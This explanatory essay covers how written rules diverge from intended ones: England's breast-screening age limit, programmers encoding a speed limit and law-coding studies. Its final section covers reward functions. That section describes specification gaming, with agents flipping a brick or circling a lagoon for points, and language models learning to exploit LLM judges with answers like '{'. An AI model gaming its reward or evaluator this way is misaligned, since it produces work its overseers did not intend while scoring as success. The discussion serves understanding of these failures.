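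### What "aged 50 to 70" had meant

In the programme's early years, the people running it apparently took the upper age limit of 64 to mean the year in which a woman turned 64. The Independent Breast Screening Review found no document that explained this to the public or to staff. After the extension to 70, a 2002 guide described the range as "up to and including 70", while a 2007 leaflet addressed women "over 70", which could include a woman aged 70 and six months. People the review interviewed said that units already differed by 2004 on when to stop.

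A government strategy of 2007 avoided the problem by counting screenings instead of years. Women were to have seven, three years apart. Wales and Northern Ireland, which run their own programmes, also describe the range as 50 to 70, but they interpret it differently from each other. For the woman born in November 1947, the various rules give these results:

| Rule | Where it applied | Is she due an invitation early in 2018? |
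|---|---|---|
| until her 70th birthday | Wales | no, she turned 70 in November 2017 |
| until the end of the year she turns 70 | English software, Northern Ireland | no, that year was 2017 |
| seven invitations | the 2007 strategy | no, she has had seven |
| until her 71st birthday | the November 2013 document | yes |

A reorganisation in 2013 created the need for a precise rule by dividing responsibility for screening among three bodies. The Department of Health set policy, the new NHS England paid for the service, and the new Public Health England gave advice and checked quality. NHS England needed a written specification for its contracts with the screening units. The first version, in April, did not define the age range but stated that women "aged 71 or over" could ask to be screened, which implied that invitations continued until 71.

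In the second version, issued on 11 November, NHS England (2013) told units to keep offering screening to women "until they reach the age of 71". Elsewhere in the document, it described the service as inviting women "aged from 50 to 70 years of age" and gave the target group as "50-70". These wordings are consistent if 70 includes the whole year before the 71st birthday, but the units' software did not count age that way.

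None of the three bodies could tell the review how this version was approved. There had been no policy paper, ministerial decision or consultation, and nobody changed the software or told the units of any change. The sentence still reappeared in the specification every year.

The letters women received, which Public Health England had drafted, contained yet another rule. Women who would be "70 years or over in three years' time" would not automatically get another invitation. Taken literally, this was stricter than the software's rule. A woman born in March 1945 and screened in June 2012 would be 70 in June 2015, so under the letter's rule she would not automatically be invited again. The software would invite her, because 2015 − 1945 = 70, which was within its limit.

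### How the computer got the blame

Until 2016, the records were spread over 82 databases, and nobody could easily see the ages of invited women across the country. A new system, Breast Screening Select, made it possible to see them. In March 2017, a unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software used only the year of birth and was dropping some women before they turned 71. The unit asked Hitachi, which maintained the software, to use the full date of birth. Hitachi investigated and confirmed that the software was following the year-of-birth rule it had been set up with. Public Health England later told Hawkes that Hitachi had called the matter a local issue. Hitachi replied that it had passed on the concerns and that the agency had failed to act.

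Public Health England itself found the pattern at the end of 2017 and suspected the AgeX trial, which tests an extra invitation for women aged 47 to 49 or 71 to 73. Since 2009, the software had randomly decided for each batch whether to add the younger or the older group. It treated a woman as 71 from 1 January of the year she turned 71, so she entered the trial while still 70 and had an even chance of an invitation. To anyone who believed that 70-year-olds were entitled to an invitation, the trial seemed to deny some women theirs.

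The trial team told Public Health England that the software was not excluding anyone by mistake, and the agency's own lead for quality assurance explained that the cut-off came from an old decision to use the year of birth. After taking internal legal advice, the agency still treated the 2013 wording as the correct rule. The Independent Breast Screening Review criticised this decision because the lawyers had not known how the screening units worked in practice.

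There was also a genuine software error, but it began in July 2016, not 2009. According to the University of Oxford, new software gave units the option of inviting women who were still 70 but would turn 71 later that calendar year. It should have kept these women out of the trial, where half of them would get no invitation, but it didn't. Some 70-year-olds entered the trial until January 2018, and the researchers have excluded them from their main analysis.

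The Oxford team calls this the only relevant IT error. The review describes another problem, with batches that ran over the New Year. Suppose staff create a batch in November 2015 for screenings in December and January. A woman born on 15 December 1945 is due on 1 December 2015, when she is 69, so she should be invited under any of the English rules. But if staff enter January 2016 as the selection date, the software calculates her age as 2016 − 1945 = 71 and puts her in the trial.

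The company that maintained the software in 2009 had asked whether it should use the selection date for this purpose. The official in charge said yes, even though units were known to enter the date in different ways. A program that can treat a 69-year-old as 71 because of a plausible date also has a design fault, though the Oxford team may regard this as a mistake in using the software. The problem affected only a small number of women.

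### Counting the women

Public Health England wrote to about 196,000 women. Hunt (2018) told Parliament in June that up to 174,000 had been affected. The agency later found that about 74,000 of the 196,000 were on its list by mistake, which left about 122,000. The review examined the records of those 122,000, who make up the last three groups in this table, and found that they had very different claims to a missed invitation:

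| Group | Women | Had they missed an invitation? |
|---|---|---|
| on the list by mistake | 74,000 | no |
| last invited before November 2010 | 55,000 | only if the 2013 wording applied before anyone wrote it |
| last invited from November 2010 onwards | 62,000 | only if the 2013 wording was the rule |
| missed through real errors | 5,000 | yes, under any of the English rules |

The review uses November 2010 as an illustrative cut-off. A woman last invited before then would have been due again before November 2013, when the new wording did not yet exist. The specification gave no starting date for the change but covered the financial year 2014–15, so a cut-off in April 2011 would be equally reasonable. That would move some women from the group of 62,000 to the group of 55,000, but the woman born in November 1947 belongs with the 62,000 on either date.

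Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) gives two reasons for counting back to 2009. The agency had at first suspected that the trial, which started that year, was the cause. It also wanted to be cautious, and 2009 was the first year when every part of England had extended screening to 70. Caution could justify offering women an extra appointment, but it was a poor reason to tell them they had missed one.

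The 5,000 real errors had ordinary causes. Staff had to type the same age limits into two systems and sometimes entered them wrongly. A woman who moved house could join an area that had just been screened, and might wait up to five years unless a monthly check found her. Units also fell behind schedule. If a woman was due at 70 and her unit was late, she could pass the age limit before it invited her. In Scotland, which used different software, 1,762 women did not receive their final invitation because of repeated delays of this kind.

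The estimate of harm also depended on which women should have been invited. Hawkes reported a calculation by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who used the programme's claim that each 1,400 screenings prevent one early death and assumed that 70% of invited women attend. For 450,000 women, the result is 225 shortened lives (450,000 ÷ 1,400 × 0.7). It is about 34 for the groups of 62,000 and 5,000 combined, and two or three for the 5,000 alone. *Independent Breast Screening Review* (Brine, 2018), a ministerial statement to Parliament, gave Public Health England's revised estimate as zero to 34.

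The missed invitations could plausibly have shortened no lives. Hawkes quoted an epidemiologist who pointed out that nobody knew the effect of missing one screening after 20 years of regular screening. Screening also finds more growths in older women that would never have caused trouble, and as many as 800 women may have avoided unnecessary biopsies and operations because they weren't invited.

### Was there an incident at all?

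The review called it "a matter of debate" whether the 2013 document had changed government policy, and set out two views. On one view, the document neither changed policy nor gave women good reason to expect another invitation, so "there was no incident" and ministers had received wrong advice. The evidence for this view is that nobody had decided to extend the programme. Women were also more likely to have read their letters, which told them not to expect an invitation at 70, than a contract specification.

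The number of invitations also supports this view. A woman who starts at 49 and continues until she turns 71 gets eight, at 49, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64, 67 and 70, while a woman who starts at 50, 51 or 52 gets seven. Under the 2013 wording, women who happened to start at 49 got an extra invitation, which is hard to explain as a deliberate policy.

The other view is that the specification was a public document, and women could reasonably expect the service it described. The Department of Health and NHS England had included it in their annual agreement, and NHS England's contracts with the units were based on it. The government accepted that the policy had changed. Brine told Parliament that the specification had changed it "inadvertently". Public Health England's investigation called the episode a "system failure" and found no evidence that anyone had intended a change.

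There was clearly an incident for the 5,000, but not for the 55,000, who could not have relied on a sentence that didn't exist. The 62,000 are harder to judge. The review argues convincingly that nobody meant to offer them another screening, but NHS England's contracts required one, and a woman who read the specification could not have known that the sentence was a mistake. The NHS therefore failed to provide a service it had promised in writing, which is a different failure from the computer fault that Hunt announced.

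### Why no test could settle it

A tester using boundary value analysis would check the case of a woman who is still 70 but turns 71 later that year. The software doesn't invite her. It fails the test if the expected result comes from the 2013 specification, but passes if it comes from how the programme had worked since 1988. Hitachi's 2017 check relied on the programme's past practice. Its result was correct, but it could not show whether the year-of-birth rule was right.

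More tests would not have helped, because once people understood the software, they agreed on what it did. They disagreed about what it should do, which was for ministers to decide. That question was undecided until 2013, when the specification included an answer. Nobody had chosen that answer, so it could itself have been the mistake.

Still, anyone who had tried the new sentence on a few birth dates in November 2013 would have seen that it conflicted with the software, and could have asked the Department of Health which rule it wanted before the contracts took effect.

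Medical evidence did not settle the upper age limit either. The 1986 report that led to the programme found that regular screening was beneficial from 50 but did not specify exact ages. Under the old system, a woman might be invited from 49 to 67 or from 52 to 70, and Public Health England knew of no evidence that either was better. The Oxford team calculated that using birth-year age made invitations start and stop six months earlier on average, and found no good evidence that this was better or worse for women.

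### "70 years and 364 days"

On 27 September 2018, Public Health England changed the software to use each woman's exact date of birth. First invitations should now arrive when women are 50, 51 or 52, and last invitations when they are 68, 69 or 70. Women who are screened under this system throughout still get seven invitations. Public Health England made the change before the review had reported and before the government had sought advice on where the limit should be.

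In March 2019, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* kept the 2013 limit pending advice from the UK National Screening Committee. It defined the limit as "70 years and 364 days", apparently meaning the last day before a woman's 71st birthday. This is correct unless there is a 29 February between her 70th and 71st birthdays, in which case the definition leaves out the day before she turns 71.

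For example, a woman born on 15 June 1949 turned 70 on 15 June 2019 and 71 on 15 June 2020. Because 2020 was a leap year, she was 70 years and 364 days old on 13 June, and 70 years and 365 days old on 14 June, when she was still 70 but over the stated limit. About one woman in four has such a day. The Zune's clock driver failed on a similar day, the 366th of a leap year.

The leap-year discrepancy probably had no practical effect. Public Health England built the limit into the monthly check for overdue women, but the discrepancy would matter only if a unit left an invitation until the last possible day, which would be a more serious problem in itself. The phrase may also have been only shorthand for "under 71". A programmer who took it literally would still introduce a mistake. Checking whether today's date is before the woman's 71st birthday would avoid it, because that requires no counting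 of days.

Other official attempts to state the limit exactly also have problems. The criteria for the 2018 letters included women up to 70 years, 11 months and 31 days, an age nobody reaches because the 71st birthday comes first, though this mistake excludes nobody. *Achieving and maintaining the 36 month round length*, guidance for screening units updated in July 2025, gives the upper limit as 70 years and 11 months. This works only if units count completed months, so that a woman stays at 70 years and 11 months until she turns 71. The guidance also measures age when staff select the batch, so a woman can be 71 by the time of her appointment. *Breast screening supporting information*, updated in January 2026, explains "less than 71" as "60 years and 364 days", which is ten years too low.

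Official guidance now states the upper age limit clearly, and it is the limit that officials wrote by accident in 2013. The government's current overview, *Breast screening*, gives the range as 50 "up to their 71st birthday", and the NHS's *Who breast screening is for* does the same.

Even under this wording, a woman may not be invited at 70. If she is invited just after she turns 68, she will be 71 three years later, so the invitation at 68 is her last. Public debate is less precise than the rule. In December 2025, Westminster Brief reported that a member of the House of Lords had complained that the NHS stops inviting women "at 70".

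The 2026 standards attribute the limit to a recommendation by the UK National Screening Committee. But the committee says on its *Breast cancer* page that it has never formally considered the evidence for breast screening, because the programme is older than the committee. The University of Oxford plans to publish the AgeX trial's first results on deaths in 2027–28, which should give ministers better evidence on whether to continue invitations after 71.

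## Fifty-two programmers enforce one speed limit

A speed limit seems less ambiguous than an age range of "50 to 70", because the sign shows one number and "faster than" clearly excludes it. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether programmers would agree on how to enforce one. For their paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, later a chapter of the book *Robot Law*, 52 programmers separately wrote code to issue mock speeding tickets, all using the same data from one car's hour-long commute.

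The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks. The researchers gave them speeds from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, along with a hand-made but realistic list of speed limits.

The researchers divided the students into three groups. They asked one group to implement "the letter of the law". They gave another a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and explained it aloud. The remaining group's instructions are less certain, because the sentence Ars Technica quotes from the paper seems to be missing some words. In the quoted version, this group also received the written specification. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the researchers' talk, contrasts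 the letter of the law with its intent, which would tolerate minor infractions, so the researchers probably asked this group to implement the intent.

The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing a ticket for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog.

### What "faster than the limit" leaves open

A police officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket. A car's computer takes readings continuously, so a programmer has to decide which of them make up one offence. Suppose the limit is 50 mph and the computer records the speed once a second:

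| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 49 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 53 | 56 | 57 | 56 | 52 | 50 | 51 |

One programmer issues a ticket for every reading above the limit. Another treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence. A third allows a margin of 5 mph and ignores any excess that lasts less than three seconds. The table shows how many tickets each rule produces, and what happens if the programmer uses the wrong comparison operator:

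| Rule | Tickets with `>` | Tickets with `>=` |
|---|---|---|
| One per reading over 50 | 9 | 11 |
| One per stretch over 50 | 3 | 1 |
| One per stretch over 55 that lasts at least three seconds | 1 | 1 |

The choice of rule changes the result far more than the operator does. The operator also has opposite effects under the first two rules. With `>=`, the two readings of exactly 50 become offences, which adds two tickets if each reading counts separately. If each stretch counts once, they join three stretches into one, and the driver gets two fewer tickets.

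Counting readings also makes the number of tickets depend on the equipment. For the same driving, a sensor that takes ten readings a second would produce about ten times as many tickets as one that takes a single reading a second. Even with the slower sensor, a driver who goes slightly over the limit for 20 minutes of an hour-long commute would get 1,200 tickets.

The sensor may also be off by 1 mph in either direction. If so, a reading of 51 doesn't prove that the car was going faster than 50. Ignoring the three readings of 51 leaves six tickets under the rule that counts readings and two under the rule that counts stretches. The driver can't control the speed exactly either. In the experiment, the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to it.

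A minimum duration creates another threshold. The car is above 55 at seconds 7, 8 and 9. A programmer who counts readings gets three seconds and issues a ticket, while one who subtracts 7 from 9 gets two seconds and doesn't. (Subtracting dates caused the same off-by-one error in Princeton's explanation of the Zune bug.) But it isn't obvious which programmer is right about the car, because nobody knows how fast it was going between readings.

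### A law written for human enforcement

Lawmakers had little reason to settle these questions while police officers enforced the limit. Officers catch only a small fraction of speeding drivers and usually ignore those going 5 to 10 mph over the limit, according to Ars Technica. They can also reduce the penalty by writing down a lower speed than they measured, which is why nearly a third of speeding tickets in Florida are for exactly 9 mph over the limit.

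Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators wrote many laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". A program that catches every violation therefore changes the law's effect even if it follows the text exactly. If the fine is $200 and officers catch one violation in a thousand, a driver pays an average of 20 cents per violation. Under perfect enforcement, the driver would pay $200 each time. Lawmakers who expected perfect enforcement might have chosen a smaller fine or a higher limit.

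The letter of a law is its literal meaning, which formally separates legal acts from illegal ones. The spirit of a law, or its intent, is its purpose. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) found that people consider both when they judge how much someone is to blame. Developers who ask an AI model to follow the intent of its instructions rely on the same distinction.

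The letter of the law corresponds to the written rule and its intent to the intended rule, but changing the number isn't enough to capture the intent of a speed limit. A program that allows drivers to go 10 mph over a limit of 50 effectively raises the limit to 60, and it still treats every driver at 61 alike. An officer might ignore a driver at 62 on an empty road and stop another at 55 outside a school. To reproduce those decisions, a programmer has to list the relevant circumstances in advance, which, as Hartzog told Ars Technica, requires being able to predict them.

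Discretion also lets an officer treat some drivers more harshly for bad reasons. At the conference, the audience asked whether human error, bias and corruption were better than a rigid program. Automated enforcement at least treats identical readings identically. Hartzog and colleagues propose automating some stages of enforcement and keeping human judgement in others. For example, a camera could detect speeding and a person could decide whether to issue a ticket. This keeps some flexibility, but the person reviewing the case can also be biased.

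Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. Some of them may have just disliked the idea of getting tickets. Still, if programmers find the results of their own program unacceptable, the program probably doesn't implement the rule they think people should live under.

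### How far the result can be trusted

Fifty-two students from one military academy are not a representative sample of programmers, and none had legal training. Professionals who had worked on traffic systems would know that a per-reading ticket is absurd. But public authorities often buy software from contractors who don't know the relevant law, so the students' ignorance is partly realistic.

The single drive is a smaller problem. One drive is enough to show that reasonable programs can disagree about a speed limit, but not how often they would. If the driver had never exceeded the limit, no correct program would have issued a ticket. If the driver had spent one long stretch at 20 mph over, both rules that count stretches would have produced one ticket, while the rule that counts readings would still have produced hundreds.

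The range from no tickets to one per reading is also a poor measure of how much programmers disagree when given the same task. The researchers gave the groups different instructions, and a program written to follow the letter of the law should issue more tickets than one written to tolerate minor infractions. Some programs may have contained ordinary bugs. A fair measure would compare programs within a group, after removing those that don't do what their programmers intended.

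Someone could object that vague instructions caused the disagreement, and that a more detailed specification would have removed it. Shay and colleagues thought it would at least help. In a passage that Ars Technica quotes, they warned that programmers' interpretations can vary widely unless lawmakers or the police take precautions, such as drafting a software specification and testing rigorously. We can't tell from the overall range of tickets how much their own specification helped, because that range combines all three groups. At the conference, they also suggested a committee to set standards and said the code should be open to inspection.

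Programs would still differ in some ways even if a specification answered every legal question, because programmers make mistakes. The software-engineering blog Shape of Code describes a study in which AI coding agents wrote 69 programs from one specification, and 21 of the programs failed the acceptance test. The test could catch these errors because the correct outputs were already known.

Somebody first has to decide what the correct output is for the speed limit. A specification that required one ticket per reading could make all 52 programs issue the same nine tickets for the twelve seconds in the table, and most people would still think the programs were wrong. The specification moves the decision from the programmers to whoever writes it, which is an improvement if that person has the authority to decide.

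### Later experiments on encoding law

Legal training does not guarantee that people will encode a law in the same way. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, had three legally trained research assistants translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a programming language for legal rules. In the first week, they worked alone. In the second, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of key terms before coding different sections of the Act separately. The researchers compared each pair of coders and averaged the overlap, both before and after tidying the code:

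| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Shared terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Shared rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Shared rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The paper's introduction says the rules became more similar, rising from 4.27% to 57.64%, but those figures measure the similarity of terms. The rules hardly matched until the researchers tidied them.

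These figures exaggerate the disagreement about the law. Tidying, which mostly meant making names, tenses and syntax consistent, raised the share of common terms about ninefold in the first week. The measure also counts harmless differences, such as when one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two, with the same legal result. The speed-limit experiment avoids this problem by comparing the tickets the programs issued. Witt and colleagues also warn that they had only three coders and that the change of sections makes the two weeks hard to compare.

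Agreement between coders would not prove them right. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, point out that only courts can interpret provisions authoritatively, and only when somebody disputes those provisions before them. They had language models encode part of an Australian telecommunications code and compared the results with an expert's version. One clause requires a company to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The expert had encoded only the first condition. Some models also encoded the second, and the scoring method counted their extra rules as errors.

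In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), fifteen teams wrote programs to advise people on which debts American bankruptcy law does not cancel. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Courts agree on at least one point, that each debt needs a separate assessment, so a person may have medical bills cancelled but still owe child support. The provision also contains a vague phrase, "undue hardship", for which courts use two different tests.

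Most of the resulting programs gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student. The participants didn't notice these errors. Two computer scientists read the text as letting a fraudster escape all debts by taking out a student loan. One said this "doesn't seem right", but they thought it was the law. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, while the law students spent 31.

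This study is stronger evidence than the speed-limit experiment that programmers misread law, because the researchers could check the advice against settled practice. It also weakens the case for the common recommendation to add a lawyer to the team, at least for short projects, since all the teams finished within four and a half hours. The researchers caution against applying their results to companies with large budgets and years of experience.

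Official software can have the same problems. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) finds that the electoral law for Italy's 2022 general election left the counting method partly open, so different readings give seats to different people. It also describes a case in New South Wales, Australia, where the law was ambiguous about which transfer of votes counted as the "last" one. The official specification did not settle the question because its text contradicted its outline of the program. The certified software used the faulty reading, which changed the result of a council election.

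Another way to check an encoded law is to compare its results with records of real cases, as *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) does with sources such as company disclosures and insurers' decisions. For a speed limit, the natural record would be the tickets police have written. A program that matched them would reproduce officers' usual tolerance of 5 to 10 mph, along with any bias in whom they chose to stop.

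## Reward functions: when a learning system optimises the written rule

The programmers in the speed-limit experiment disagreed about when to issue a ticket, but each wrote a procedure that others could read. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function instead of a procedure. This function is a rule that gives points for what happens, and training searches for behaviour that earns many points.

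Training repeats a short cycle. The system, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. The training program then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to higher total rewards become more likely. Suppose a robot gets one point for every second that a ball is in a box. At first it moves at random. If the ball happens to drop into the box, training makes the movements that led to this slightly more likely, and after thousands of attempts the robot may reliably get the ball into the box.

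The reward function is as explicit as the pass mark in `score > 50`, but it specifies only what earns points, and the agent may earn them in a way the designer never considered. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of this by the time they published *Specification gaming* (2020). Two of the best known, involving a brick and a boat, come from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI respectively. A third story, about a drone, has much weaker sources.

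### The brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. The simplest reward gave one point for each step in which the bricks were stacked. This reward matched the goal, but the arm learned nothing from it because random movements almost never stack the bricks.

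The researchers therefore added smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In the published version, the arm gets 0.125 points per step when its fingers are close to the brick, 0.25 when it has grasped the brick, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

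While they were designing these rewards, they found the arm collecting the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. The program had measured the height from "the wrong reference point on the brick", as Popov and colleagues put it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face. If a brick is 2 cm tall, the choice of point has this effect:

| Position of the brick | Height of bottom face | Height of centre | Height of top face |
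|---|---|---|---|
| upright on the table | 0 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm |
| upside down on the table | 2 cm | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| held upright, 3 cm above the table | 3 cm | 4 cm | 5 cm |

Flipping the brick raises its bottom face by 2 cm but leaves its centre at the same height, so a rule based on the centre would not have rewarded the flip. A flipped 2 cm brick would still fail a 3 cm test, so the faulty version probably had a lower threshold, gave more reward for greater height, or counted moments when the brick was in the air. Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for height, while *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of their list, says the height had to exceed a threshold.

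The list includes a similar case from 2008, in which a researcher bred simulated creatures to jump. The score was the height reached by whichever body part had started lowest. The creatures grew a tall pole and tipped themselves over, which raised that part without a jump.

In another failed version of the brick task, the arm held the brick but didn't stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. If the arm has grasped the brick by step 30, holding it until the end earns 120 × 0.25 = 30 points. If it instead starts to stack at step 60, it has earned 7.5 points by then, gets nothing for perhaps five steps, and earns another 85 points if it succeeds. Trying to stack is therefore better on average only if it succeeds more than about 26% of the time. An untrained arm succeeds less often than that, so training can settle on holding the brick.

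Under the published reward values, stacking earns four times as much per step as grasping, so neither flipping nor holding the brick would have scored highest. A fault in one of the smaller rewards was enough to keep the system from learning to earn the largest one.

The researchers also found that the simplest reward was enough, without the smaller ones, when they started each attempt from a point partway through a successful one. The arm was then often close to stacking the brick already.

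### The boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used these points as the reward, assuming they would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

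The trained agent steered into a lagoon and circled there, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

Suppose the course has 40 targets of equal value and the boat takes six seconds to circle the lagoon, hitting three targets each time. It hits a target every two seconds on average, so after 80 seconds it has as many points as a boat that hit every target on the course. Each further circle puts it three targets further ahead. If the targets did not reappear, the boat could hit only three in the lagoon and would have to move on to earn more points.

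Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, but OpenAI says they were the game's own score. The game's makers wrote the scoring for people who already wanted to win a race, and it probably worked well enough for them. The rule failed when a machine applied it without the assumptions people brought to it, as with a speed limit written for police officers.

Some rewards of this kind are easy to fix. In a 1998 experiment described in *Specification Gaming Examples*, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. If each metre towards the goal earns a point, a loop that goes 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10 points every time. Subtracting a point for each metre away reduces the loop's score to zero.

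Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest form, the designer gives each situation *s* a value Φ(*s*), and the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). These differences add up to zero over any closed loop, so a boat rewarded this way for its position along the course would gain nothing by circling.

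### The drone

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019), a law article, opens with engineers training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. The drone improved for a while, but then began to turn away from the centre and leave the circle when it came near the edge. The engineers eventually realised that whenever it had left the circle during tests, they had switched it off and someone had carried it back inside to start again, so leaving had become the best way to reach the centre from near the edge.

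Suppose the drone needs ten seconds to fly from the edge to the middle. Carrying it back takes a minute, but the drone is off then, so in its records it leaves the circle and is immediately closer to the centre. This explanation works only if the training software treated the flights before and after the interruption as one attempt. If the software ended the attempt when the drone left, rewards from the next flight would not have made leaving more likely. The article doesn't say which the software did.

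The reward formula may have been correct, but the test procedure was flawed. Krakovna and colleagues would count that procedure as part of the specification too, since they include the choice of training environment in it.

It is safer to treat the story as a second-hand anecdote, because the evidence for it is thin. Lemley and Casey's only source is a presentation at a Stanford e-commerce conference in June 2014, and they say that, as far as they know, nobody had described the case in print before. They don't name the engineers or the company, or say what the reward was. Yet they later count the drone among "countless documented instances" of unforeseen robot behaviour.

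The behaviour it describes is plausible, though, because *Specification Gaming Examples* lists similar cases with named sources. In 2013, a program playing the video game Bubble Bobble let its character die to move to the place where it reappeared. In a football simulation from 2019, a player facing only the goalkeeper kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper had to throw it back in, which gave the player a clear shot at the goal.

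| Case | Intended rule | Written rule | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick | grasp the brick, then stack it | reward a high bottom face as a sign of grasping | when the brick turns over |
| Boat | finish the race quickly | reward each target hit | when targets reappear and circling earns more than racing |
| Drone | fly to the centre and stay inside the circle | reward flight towards the centre, in tests where people carry the drone back | at the edge of the circle |

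### How search finds a rare exploit

In the grading program, the number of wrong results depends on how many candidates happen to score 50. A learning system can make its own faulty cases more common, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. If a flaw in the rule earns points, the system can learn to exploit it, much as an attacker looks for a boundary value.

The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-*n* selection, in which a system makes *n* attempts, a program scores them all, and only the highest-scoring attempt is kept. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring rule and outscores every honest attempt. A single attempt has a 0.01% chance of being the exploit. The chance that it isn't is 0.9999, so the chance that none of 10,000 attempts is an exploit is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

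1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

On average there is one exploit per 10,000 attempts, but some sets of 10,000 contain several and others contain none.

To see what this does to quality, suppose honest attempts are spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect), the scoring rule ranks them correctly, and the exploit is worthless. The best of *n* honest attempts then has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1). Multiplying this by the chance that there is no exploit gives the average quality of the selected attempt:

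| Attempts | Chance of selecting an exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.001 |

With 10,000 attempts, the scoring rule gives worse results than choosing at random. A designer who tested it with no more than 100 would conclude that it worked very well and that more attempts would improve the results. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall in results as a common trend in best-of-*n* selection.

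A better training algorithm can make a faulty reward more harmful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, so the weaker algorithm's result can be closer to what the designer wanted. But strong algorithms also find good solutions that people have overlooked. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and proved pivotal.

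### When the simple model fails

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of being an exploit, that an exploit always outscores honest attempts, and that the highest-scoring attempt is kept. If the scoring rule accepts the exploit only half the time, the chance of selecting one from 10,000 attempts drops from 63% to 39%. Wahi (2026) also points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an evaluator can give wrong scores without doing harm. If it adds five points to every attempt, the ranking and the choice stay the same.

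*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found no sign that selecting between possible next actions increased exploitation. A model acting as judge classed only 17 of the 2,300 attempts that passed their tests as reward hacking, and no selection setting differed significantly from its baseline. The system used another model to choose actions, apparently by how much progress they seemed to make, so it was probably not selecting directly by the score that an exploit would have raised.

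The assumption of a fixed probability fails in ordinary reinforcement learning, because each reward makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, using other language models to judge its answers. Some of these judges accept an answer that consists only of "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, 19 of the model's 174,760 answers (about 1 in 9,200) matched at least one of 14 such patterns.

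That is close to the 1 in 10,000 in the calculation. A training run had 76,800 answers, so under the simple model at least one attempted exploit was almost certain. The researchers counted five attempts in one run, but the model didn't learn to exploit the judge in that run or in any other that started from these natural rates.

Selection needs to find an exploit only once, whereas training usually has to reward it many times before it becomes common. To study this, Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce the patterns more often. In the 12 main runs where an exploit then took hold, training had rewarded the pattern between 234 and 804 times beforehand. The researchers could predict which pattern would take hold first by multiplying how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. If 4% of the 256 answers in a training step are "{" and the judge accepts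 63% of those, the pattern earns about six rewards per step. The pattern with the most rewards per step took hold first in all 12 runs, while the pattern with the highest acceptance rate did so in only six.

All the exploits took hold on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces an accepted answer more the further its score is above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers, the reinforcement strength is √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)), which is about 1.9 when *q* is 20% and 0.7 when *q* is 65%. On an easy problem most honest answers also pass, so an exploit has little advantage over them.

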